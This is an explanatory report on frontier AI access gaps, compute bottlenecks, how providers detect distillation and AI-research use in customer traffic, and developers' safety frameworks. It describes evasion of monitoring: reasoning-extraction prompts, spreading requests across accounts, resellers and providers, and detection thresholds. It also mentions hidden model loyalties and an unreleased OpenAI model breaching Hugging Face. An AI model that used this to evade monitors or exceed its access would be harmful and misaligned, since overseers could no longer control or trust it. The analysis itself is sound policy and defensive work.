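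Forethought expects access to advanced AI to narrow, partly because there may be fewer frontier developers. Training costs are rising, governments may merge projects, and the first company to automate its research may outpace the rest. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, put a 40% chance on software improvements alone producing three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. In that case, a four-month lead would be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. By his estimate, though, slower progress is more likely.

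The report also gives some reasons to expect that power will not become concentrated. Only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to the frontier with relatively little computing power. High profits attract new competitors, and someone may steal a leading model. Forethought considers these reasons weaker than the reasons to expect concentration, but offers no calculation to support this.

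Access may also narrow inside a company. Today a developer has to give many employees access to its best models so that they can do their work. If AI systems replace those employees, only senior leaders may still have access, and a chief executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring. Competition between companies would not prevent this, since it could happen inside each of them.

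Forethought's remedies depend on the ability. It wants developers to share general intellectual and strategic abilities with the public where possible. It would keep military research abilities restricted, under the supervision of several government bodies. For AI research, it wants access to go to employees from several teams, outside auditors, and evaluators such as the government institutes. It also says that no small group of executives should have much stronger research abilities than everyone else, whether through better models or more computing power.

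This proposal is narrower than selling an automated researcher to every customer. Forethought wants auditors to have one mainly because a company with a much stronger model could hide a secret loyalty from auditors using weaker models. It also admits that restrictions on AI research are hard to write. Someone who trains a model with a hidden loyalty may be planning a coup, or may be testing a method of detection, like the safety researcher who deliberately trains a flawed model. Forethought suggests that developers could allow such work by default, log it and compare it with the person's official duties. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more people's approval.

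Clymer and colleagues are more cautious about spreading these abilities. They accept that wider access may reduce the concentration of power and strengthen defences against misuse. But once a model can rapidly improve itself enough to cause a catastrophe, they would withhold it until society has shown it can withstand an attack. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, instead proposes giving rival developers access to internal models, partly because companies would then gain less from building self-improving ones. Whether access for ordinary customers would spread power is a separate question, because customers differ in what they can do with it.

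### How large the advantage becomes

The *access gap* is the difference between the models a developer uses internally and those outsiders can use at the same time. A formula shows when this gap grows. The speed-up is how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. Suppose the developer's speed-up doubles every *D* months, and outsiders use models that are *L* months older.

- The developer's speed-up after *t* months is S × 2<sup>t/D</sup>, where S is the speed-up at the start.
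- The outsiders' speed-up at the same date is S × 2<sup>(t−L)/D</sup>.
- Dividing one by the other gives the developer's advantage, 2<sup>L/D</sup>.

If outsiders are four months behind and the speed-up doubles every four months, the advantage is 2<sup>4/4</sup>, or twofold. If they are six months behind and the speed-up doubles every three months, the advantage is 2<sup>6/3</sup>, or fourfold.

The time *t* has dropped out, so the advantage stays constant as long as *L* and *D* do. In the twofold case, the developer might start with a speed-up of 4 while outsiders have 2. A year later the speed-ups are 32 and 16, so the developer is still only twice as fast. Exponential growth alone therefore doesn't imply a widening proportional gap. A constant twofold advantage can still matter, since the developer does two years of an outsider's research every year.

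The advantage grows if *D* shrinks, which would happen if each round of the loop took less time than the last. If outsiders stayed four months behind, a fall in *D* from four months to one would raise the advantage from 2 to 16. The advantage also grows if *L* increases. If a developer stops releasing models, *L* increases by one month every month, and the advantage doubles every *D* months. The prediction by Stix and colleagues that companies will release less is therefore important to the argument.

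*Model access for third parties*, a LessWrong essay from mid-2026, estimates that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. It uses a forecast, the AI Futures model, to show how such a delay could affect software research. The last column of the table below divides the developer's speed-up by the outsiders'.

| Forecast date | Developer's speed-up | Outsiders 3 months behind | Outsiders 6 months behind | Developer's advantage |
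|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 | 1.4 or 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 or 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 or 190 |

The delay is the same throughout each column, so the whole increase comes from *D*. For outsiders three months behind, the figures imply a doubling time of about six months in June 2028 and about three weeks in May 2029. These are forecasts, and the outsiders' speed-ups for June 2028 are guesses made for the essay. According to the essay, the table probably exaggerates the gap for the outsiders under discussion, mostly safety researchers and auditors, because AI speeds up much of their work less than it speeds up programming.

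A gap can also exist without any delay. Kwon and Casper write that developers' staff often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, while the public version refuses some. If the public version refuses to help with AI research, its users get little speed-up even if it came out the same day as the internal one.

### Whether computing power limits the loop

The formula leaves out computing power. A model might propose a thousand research ideas in an afternoon, but its developer may have enough chips to test only ten. The developer's speed-up would then level off. Outsiders would reach the same speed-up *L* months later, and the advantage from having a newer model would disappear.

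Whether this happens depends on how easily careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. If σ is above 1, a developer can make up for a shortage of chips with more or better researchers, human or AI. If σ is below 1, extra researchers become less and less useful without extra chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how AI companies' purchases changed with prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, computing power and researchers are probably substitutes. From 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58. This suggests that a shortage of chips would not stop the loop.

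They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, not just computing power in general. Such experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a million automated researchers would achieve nothing extra unless the company could also run more large experiments.

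The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. If σ is above 1, software improvements alone could cause an explosion, as long as research speeds up faster than new ideas become harder to find. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers could have started one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

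They do not choose between the estimates, and it is hard to see how they could with this data. If general computing power were the right measure, adding the size of frontier models to the calculation should not have changed the result, but it did, which counts against the estimate of 2.58. However, the estimate of −0.10 depends heavily on the assumption that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, a fraction taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong fraction would not affect the result if the true fraction stayed constant, but could badly distort it if the true fraction changed over time. Another estimate is that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. When estimates for one company in one year differ this much, nobody can say with confidence how the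 fraction changed over a decade.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, took a different approach and estimated the strength of the whole loop. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a developer added no more people, chips or data. In their model this happens when three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

1. **The return to research.** They set this at 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the effort that went into improving them had both roughly tripled each year.
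2. **The capability gained from more efficient training.** They estimate this at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Training that is about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points.
3. **The extra research effort gained from one more point on that index.** Nobody has measured this well, so they worked out how high it would have to be. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, each point would have to make research 15% more productive.

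Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since early 2025. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of about four. The product of the three numbers is therefore about 0.6, below the threshold. They think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself by September 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

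Below the threshold, AI still speeds up research, but progress cannot keep accelerating without more chips, people or data. Cunningham and colleagues also expect temporary "growth spurts". AI may quickly improve the parts of training where results are easy to check, such as kernels, until little further improvement is possible. If kernels already use half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI research can at most double their efficiency. A developer could gain a lead from such a spurt, then have to wait for progress on something AI cannot yet improve while its rivals go through the same spurt.

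People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be completed, including some that only humans can do. More efficient AI lets the same chips do more of the automated tasks, but the project still has to wait for people to do the rest. More capable AI reduces the number of tasks that need a human. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it cannot settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

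Scarce computing power would weaken the case for a sudden, secret breakaway more than the case for concentration. If chips limit progress, the company with the most chips keeps its advantage even when its rivals have equally good models. But it has to pay for those chips, and it would lose revenue if it stopped selling its best models. A commenter on *Model access for third parties* asked how companies could keep growing that way. The essay's author replied that they might sell existing models more widely, show new ones privately to investors or get government money. This is plausible for a while, because outside investment pays for most of what AI developers spend, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

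### Whether ideas leak

A developer's lead also depends on how long it can keep its methods secret. Methods spread when researchers change jobs or publish papers. Competitors can also learn what is possible from a public model and train on its outputs.

The record of open-weight models suggests that leads do not last long. In April 2025 Forethought wrote that less well-funded groups could often match frontier abilities one to a couple of years later. In 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months, or eight points on its capabilities index. If each point makes research 9% more productive, users of the closed models would have about a twofold advantage, which is substantial but far below the numbers in the 2029 forecasts.

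This evidence comes from a period when developers were still releasing most of their best models. Competitors can copy a model's answers only if they have access to it. If companies release less, the remaining leaks will come mostly through people, and automated research would leave fewer people who know how the newest methods work. The same delay would also put competitors further behind. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* points out that a two-month head start on information could be worth far more during an intelligence explosion, because more would happen in those two months. In the formula, this is the effect of a shorter *D* with the same *L*.

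### From a technical lead to power

A company far ahead in AI research does not automatically control anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that are useful across the economy. AI improves most easily at tasks with answers a computer can check, such as making a training program run faster. A developer's models could become extraordinarily good at these tasks while remaining mediocre at managing a hospital or negotiating a treaty. The gains could spill over, for example if the research produced a model that learned new jobs quickly, but until they do, the speed of a company's AI research is a poor measure of its economic power.

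So far, better models have changed the wider economy slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, published in early 2026, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They also cite evidence that consumers gain much more from chatbots than companies earn by selling them. Competition probably helps explain why, since customers can switch to a similar model. A developer with no close rival could charge much more, or use its model to enter other industries itself. The current split of the gains is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if one developer broke away from its rivals.

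Apollo Research warns that a company with a large enough lead could rival the political power of sovereign states without being subject to democratic checks. Forethought describes specific ways a small group could use AI to take power: designing weapons without human staff who might report it, hacking autonomous military systems, or planning a conventional seizure of power. Forethought acknowledges that all of these require AI far more capable than what existed in 2025. Producing the weapons would also require factories, and the hacking would require armed forces that had already automated much of their fighting.

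Governments can also intervene before a company gets that far, because frontier developers depend on data centres, which need land, electricity and permits. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to use AI to seize power, so state control would not remove the danger it describes. Forethought opposes merging the leading companies into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, partly because no independent group would then have models good enough to check the project's work.

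The Washington think tank IFP, in a 2026 report on automated AI research, calls the risks of concentrated power speculative, but takes them seriously because companies have often used imbalances of power to cause widespread harm. "Speculative" seems fair. Economists have begun to measure the feedback loop, but the claim that a research lead could become political control still rests on scenarios and historical comparison. Hacking is probably the route to power that a lead in software would shorten most, since it needs little physical production. Forethought therefore proposes giving powerful cyber abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, and monitoring how they use them, before widening access.

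## How providers detect model-building in customer traffic

A provider can enforce a rule about AI research only if it can recognise the research in its customers' traffic. Most of what providers have published on this concerns distillation rather than research assistance. They can use the same tools to detect both, but only distillation requires a customer to send a great deal of similar traffic.

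### Classifiers on single requests

A classifier can check each request as it arrives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 lists new classifiers for distillation attempts and for work that accelerates frontier AI development. Anthropic prioritized coverage over precision (the share of flags that are correct) to launch the model sooner, and said it would improve precision later. Customers soon complained of false positives.

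The best clue to distillation in a single request is an attempt to obtain the model's full reasoning, which developers usually hide. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distillers may ask for step-by-step reasoning on hard science problems, give the model a piece of reasoning to criticise, or have it grade another model's answers and explain its marks. The brief adds that all of these requests have benign uses, which makes detection difficult. A physics teacher also wants worked steps, and a bank testing its own chatbot needs a grader that explains its marks.

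Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google's systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. The campaign's purpose was probably to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google inferred this from the breadth of the questions, which a single prompt could not have shown.

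A classifier can recognise the subject of a research request, such as code that splits a language model across many chips, but seldom the scale or purpose of the work. An engineer who asks why a training job has stalled wants to fix it, and the question may reveal neither.

### When the target is rare

Frontier model development is also rare, so most of the flags from even an accurate classifier can be wrong. Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 requests are frontier model development, and its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 requests correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

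| | Frontier model development | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |

Suppose a classifier screens a million requests, 100 of which are for model-building. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary requests, only 90 of its roughly 1,090 flags are correct, or 8%. Most flags are wrong because ordinary requests outnumber model-building ones by almost 10,000 to 1. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only 90 ordinary requests, or about 1 in 11,000.

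Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the provider does with a flag. If it answers flagged requests with a slightly weaker model, it may accept inconveniencing permitted users 1,000 times in a million requests. If it closes accounts after a single flag, it will be wrong about eleven times for each time it is right.

### Patterns across an account

An account's history contains more evidence than a single prompt. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that once, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. It looks for a huge volume of requests in a few areas, a repetitive structure, and subjects especially valuable for training a model.

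An engineer who uses the model for research assistance sends fewer requests, and they vary. The engineer may ask about a crash one day, a slow data loader the next, and a chart of results the day after. The provider would have to notice that these requests belong to one project, perhaps from code that keeps reappearing or a reference to thousands of chips in an error log. This is easier when the customer uses a coding agent, because the agent sends the provider every file it reads.

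Counting flags by account also helps. Suppose the million requests in the example come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each. Five accounts belong to frontier developers, each of which sends 20 frontier requests and 80 ordinary ones. The classifier flags about 18 requests from each developer. An ordinary account averages 0.1 false flags. If the errors fall at random, about 950 ordinary accounts have at least one flag, and one or two have three or more. The chance that any of them has five or more is below one in a thousand. A provider that investigates every account with five or more flags will find all five developers and almost certainly nobody else.

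In practice, errors cluster. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that Anthropic's safety classifiers repeatedly and wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, programmers with security-related questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed their characters' combat statistics. A customer whose ordinary work resembles the activity a classifier is meant to detect will be wrongly flagged every day.

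Safety researchers are in this position. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 accounts belong to researchers who train small models with deliberate flaws, using much the same software as a frontier developer. The classifier wrongly flags 30 of each researcher's 100 requests, which makes 600 false flags. If all the other customers together receive 400, the overall error rate is still 0.1%. But now 25 accounts have five or more flags, and only five of them belong to frontier developers. Raising the threshold would exclude the developers before the researchers, because the developers have about 18 flags each and the researchers about 30. Another month of traffic wouldn't help, because each researcher would collect another 30 flags.

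To separate the two groups, the provider needs facts that the requests may not contain, such as who the customer is and how large its training runs are. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It found that it could not reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields where the same work can help or harm, so a classifier alone could not allow the good uses and prevent the bad ones. Anthropic wants to also use information about accounts and institutions, and to offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it trusts. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI research, where permitted and restricted work can share whole files of code.

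### Links between accounts

A distiller can also spread its requests across so many accounts that none looks unusual. In the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, about 24,000 fraudulent accounts produced over 16 million exchanges, or roughly 700 each. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports a later accusation against the Chinese company Alibaba, in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily exceed in a morning.

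Providers therefore look for signs that one operator controls many accounts. Anthropic noticed that accounts used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods. Such signs don't depend on the content of the requests, so they could be as useful for detecting research assistance as for detecting distillation. If a frontier developer in the example spread its 20 requests over 20 accounts, each account would have at most one correct flag, and hundreds of innocent accounts would each have a false one. The provider would have to link the 20 accounts to notice anything unusual.

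Links between accounts can also be misleading. Students at one university may share an internet address, and all the customers of a small software firm may reach the provider through one account. Anthropic found a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A provider that links such accounts still doesn't know which requests come from a developer of AI models.

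### Grouping conversations with Clio

The methods above require a provider to know roughly what it is looking for. Anthropic built Clio, which it described in December 2024, partly to find uses that nobody had predicted. Clio has models sort conversations by subject, so that staff can study patterns across millions of them without reading each one. It works in five steps:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Clio also records simple facts such as the number of turns.
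2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers. A standard method called k-means then groups descriptions whose numbers are close together.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing help to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy.
5. Staff explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by other measures, such as how often the safety classifiers flagged each group.

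To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects they knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, analyzing the million requests in the example would cost about $490, so a provider could afford to examine its traffic regularly.

Clio is well suited to detecting distillation because it groups requests by meaning. A distiller who rewords the same task thousands of times may escape a program that looks for repeated phrases, but Clio's descriptions of the requests will still be similar. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that someone was coordinating the accounts, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also helped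 Anthropic find several accounts reselling access to Claude without permission.

Clio is less suited to detecting research assistance. It might produce a group called "debug distributed training of language models", but that group would contain students, chip companies and frontier developers. It might also produce no such group. In a sample of a million conversations, Clio found thousands of groups, so the average group had hundreds of members at most. A hundred frontier requests in the example could easily be absorbed into a larger group about debugging code. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish a user's intent and isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, even when a single case could matter a great deal.

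Anthropic has since added tools aimed at distillation. By February 2026, these included detectors for coordinated accounts and "behavioral fingerprinting", which looks for characteristic patterns of use in API traffic.

Clio's privacy protections also depend on why Anthropic is using it. When Anthropic studies general usage, Clio discards groups with too few accounts, and a model removes any group whose summary contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the resulting groups. This finding doesn't apply to safety investigations, where Anthropic omits both protections and authorised staff can trace Clio's results to individual accounts. Some loss of privacy is unavoidable in these investigations because Anthropic has to identify an account before it can suspend it.

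Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that even the protected version has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from Clio's results.

### Human review and the February 2026 report

Anthropic treats Clio's groups as leads and doesn't automatically suspend accounts because of them. A small number of authorised staff read the flagged conversations and decide what to do. They can also check a request's metadata (information other than its text), which can help them link a suspicious pattern to a specific company and accuse it.

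On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the three got access through fraudulent accounts and resellers.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
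| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the coordination of tools | Metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic had "high confidence" in all three attributions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An ordinary business would be unlikely to move millions of requests so quickly.

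DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader falls between distillation and research assistance. Claude marked answers against set criteria, and DeepSeek could use the marks as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says some distillers want tens of thousands of new tasks to train a model on, a request that a research engineer might also make. In these cases, Anthropic could recognise the work by its volume.

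The accusations warrant caution. Anthropic published its conclusions but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. It also competes with all three companies and used the report to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, placed the dispute in a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method that AI companies routinely apply to their own models. Its case is strongest on the false accounts and the breach of its terms, because those accusations don't depend on whether distillation is normal.

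The evidence is weaker on how much the copying helped. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these developers depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. The number of exchanges cannot establish this. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be about three times the number of examples used to train Stanford's Alpaca, which did not match the best models. Anthropic later wrote that its own experiments had produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected. That makes a benefit plausible, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also did their own research, and nobody outside these companies can separate the two contributions.

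OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. It said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its access restrictions and hide where their requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically for distillation. According to the Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of avoiding its defences. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appeared in The News. An analysis in Just Security treats the memo as corroboration of Anthropic's account. The memo supports the accusation against DeepSeek, but it comes from another American competitor.

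The Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings on the same day that OpenAI sent its memo. It blamed private companies and researchers around the world, not only in China, for distilling other companies' models, but did not name any of them. American companies have been most willing to name Chinese developers. This may be partly because Chinese developers do the most copying and partly because policymakers in Washington want to hear about China.

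### Alibaba and the discovery of research assistance

In September 2026, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, the largest campaign it had measured. The count it gave lawmakers in June did not include at least 122 million of these. Either most of the traffic came after the period that count covered, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. Both suggest that a provider can detect a campaign without being able to stop it quickly. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to another pool.

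The case is also rare evidence of research assistance. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure for developing models, make reinforcement learning environments and advance its research into model architecture (the design of the network itself). Anthropic attributes this work to the same operators as the distillation, and may well have noticed it only because it was already investigating their accounts. If so, the case shows that a provider can recognise research assistance once it knows who the customer is. It is much weaker evidence that a provider could find an AI developer who wanted only engineering help and sent a few hundred requests a week.

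### Sharing findings between companies

A developer that uses Claude, GPT and Gemini leaves part of the evidence with each provider. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Government, April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun to share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. If Anthropic bans a network of accounts, this sharing lets OpenAI check whether the same network is using GPT. Anthropic says it also gives technical indicators to cloud companies and the authorities. IFP recommends that several US government agencies help the industry with this work.

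Companies would find it harder to share evidence of research assistance than details of fraudulent accounts, which reveal little about anyone's legitimate business. A description of what a customer is building could reveal its trade secrets to the companies it hopes to compete with. If the three largest providers told each other which customers were building rival models, and all then refused to serve them, it could look like the kind of agreement that competition law treats harshly.

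### Privacy and data retention

Every method that compares requests over time needs some record of them. Anthropic's early Clio investigations therefore left out trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Claude Fable 5 and its successors overrode existing zero-retention agreements and applied on other companies' platforms too. Customers who wanted to use the model could not opt out. A hospital or law firm that had negotiated zero retention to protect confidential records had to choose between that protection and Anthropic's best public model.

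The rule gives Anthropic only a limited record of past requests. When an organisation with zero retention turns on storage for a workspace (a separate area within its account), the change covers only new requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic may then access the stored data for safety and security purposes. Thirty days of data is enough to reveal a distillation campaign that sends thousands of requests a day. A six-month training project may be harder to recognise, because Anthropic holds only the latest month of requests unless it has already flagged and kept earlier ones.

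Businesses objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. In August, OpenAI began testing its monitoring system for zero-retention customers, according to *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026). *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described Anthropic's response two weeks later, a planned system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that would give customers the privacy of zero retention while automated monitoring continued. Anthropic says it is introducing the system in phases from the fall of 2026, with an option for customers to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Willing's headline was premature, because the standard retention rules otherwise still apply to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

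Such systems may work well against distillation, because software can detect thousands of similar requests without a person reading them. Identifying research assistance more often requires judgement, so the less staff can see, the more the provider must either trust the software or restrict customers whose activity it doesn't understand.

### Resellers and split work

Resellers weaken account-based detection because one account may serve many people. Uren describes a grey market through which people in China use American models. Its customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Closing a reseller's accounts therefore cuts off many people who aren't building models, and a profitable reseller can open new accounts.

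Some resellers also record their customers' exchanges and sell them as training data. A developer that buys these records may never send the provider a request. The provider sees genuine requests for help with homework or a programming bug, and the distillation happens later on somebody else's computers. Uren doubts that the US government can do much about this market while it remains so profitable. He thinks penalties for particular companies are more promising, but that the government is unlikely to risk its relations with China over them.

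AI companies can act as resellers themselves. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges as training data. Real customers' requests are varied, so they lack the repetitive structure that reveals an ordinary distillation campaign. They also contain private information. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who thought they were using Kimi, sent internal code and working passwords from several companies. Anthropic's investigation therefore exposed the data of people who had never chosen to use Claude.

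Customers who want to hide model-building can change their behaviour once they learn what a provider looks for, so a provider's success against past campaigns probably overstates how well it will detect future ones.

A developer can easily split its research among several providers without meaning to hide anything. It might use Claude to write kernels, GPT to clean its training data and an open-weight model for anything it considers secret, because each is good or cheap at its task. Suppose one of the five developers in the example divides its 20 frontier requests equally among four providers, each with the same classifier. Each provider receives five, and the chance that its classifier flags all five is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. A provider that waits for five flags would miss the developer about 41% of the time. If it lowered the threshold to three, it would catch the developer 99%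 of the time, but it would then also investigate one or two ordinary accounts, along with every safety researcher it was already investigating.

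## Why developers came to treat customers' AI research as a risk

Looking for AI developers among customers is expensive and produces many false positives, so a provider needs a good reason to do it. Contract clauses give a commercial reason. The safety reason comes from the developers' safety frameworks, documents in which a company lists dangerous abilities its models might acquire and how it will respond if they do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all list the ability to do AI research. Most of their precautions for this ability are meant to prevent theft of the model or to control the company's own use of it. The companies give much less attention to customers who use the model for their own AI research.

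### Thresholds for automated research

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The lower one is absent from the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8. A model now reaches the threshold in either of two ways:

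1. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
2. AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because AI has automated much of the research, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic illustrates "twice as fast" with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make training three times as efficient. Together these are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

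Anthropic's plans for such a model mostly concern theft and its own staff. It wants to run ambitious security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also wants to keep central logs of all its critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Finally, it plans to get better at finding ways around the safeguards on its products. This last plan concerns customers, but not their AI research in particular.

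Anthropic separately recommends that, across the industry, any developer at this threshold be able to argue strongly that its products don't make any user, even one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't promise to meet this standard alone. The standard might cover a customer who builds a dangerous AI system with Claude's help, but Anthropic doesn't mention that case.

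Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, defines two levels of capability in AI research. A model reaches the lower level when Google has used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. It reaches the higher level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google recommends strong protection against theft at both levels, using the research institute RAND's scale of security levels, because someone with unrestricted access could use the model to build a more powerful one. At the higher level, an actor with enough computing power might do so quickly.

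Customers have restricted access to the model but could use it for the same purpose. Google covers customers by requiring its staff to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model at either level. It requires the same before putting such a model to high-risk use internally. Staff might rely on safeguards such as monitoring, limits on what the model can access, and measures against large-scale misuse. Google does not say whether using its model to train a rival model counts as misuse.

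OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. At High, OpenAI specifically requires security against theft. It also has a general rule against releasing any model at that level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

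| Framework | Threshold for AI research | Measures against theft | Measures for internal use | Measures for customers' use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Could replace all research staff, or progress doubles in speed | Ambitious security projects | Central logs of AI development, searched by AI | Testing of product safeguards in general |
| Google, April 2026 | Progress speeds up substantially; higher level: automates any capabilities team | RAND level 3, then level 4 | Safety case before high-risk use | Safety case before release |
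| OpenAI, April 2025 | Acts as a skilled engineer for every researcher; higher level: full automation | Security controls | Safeguards during development at the higher level | General rule on reducing risk before release |

OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI thought another might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by early December.

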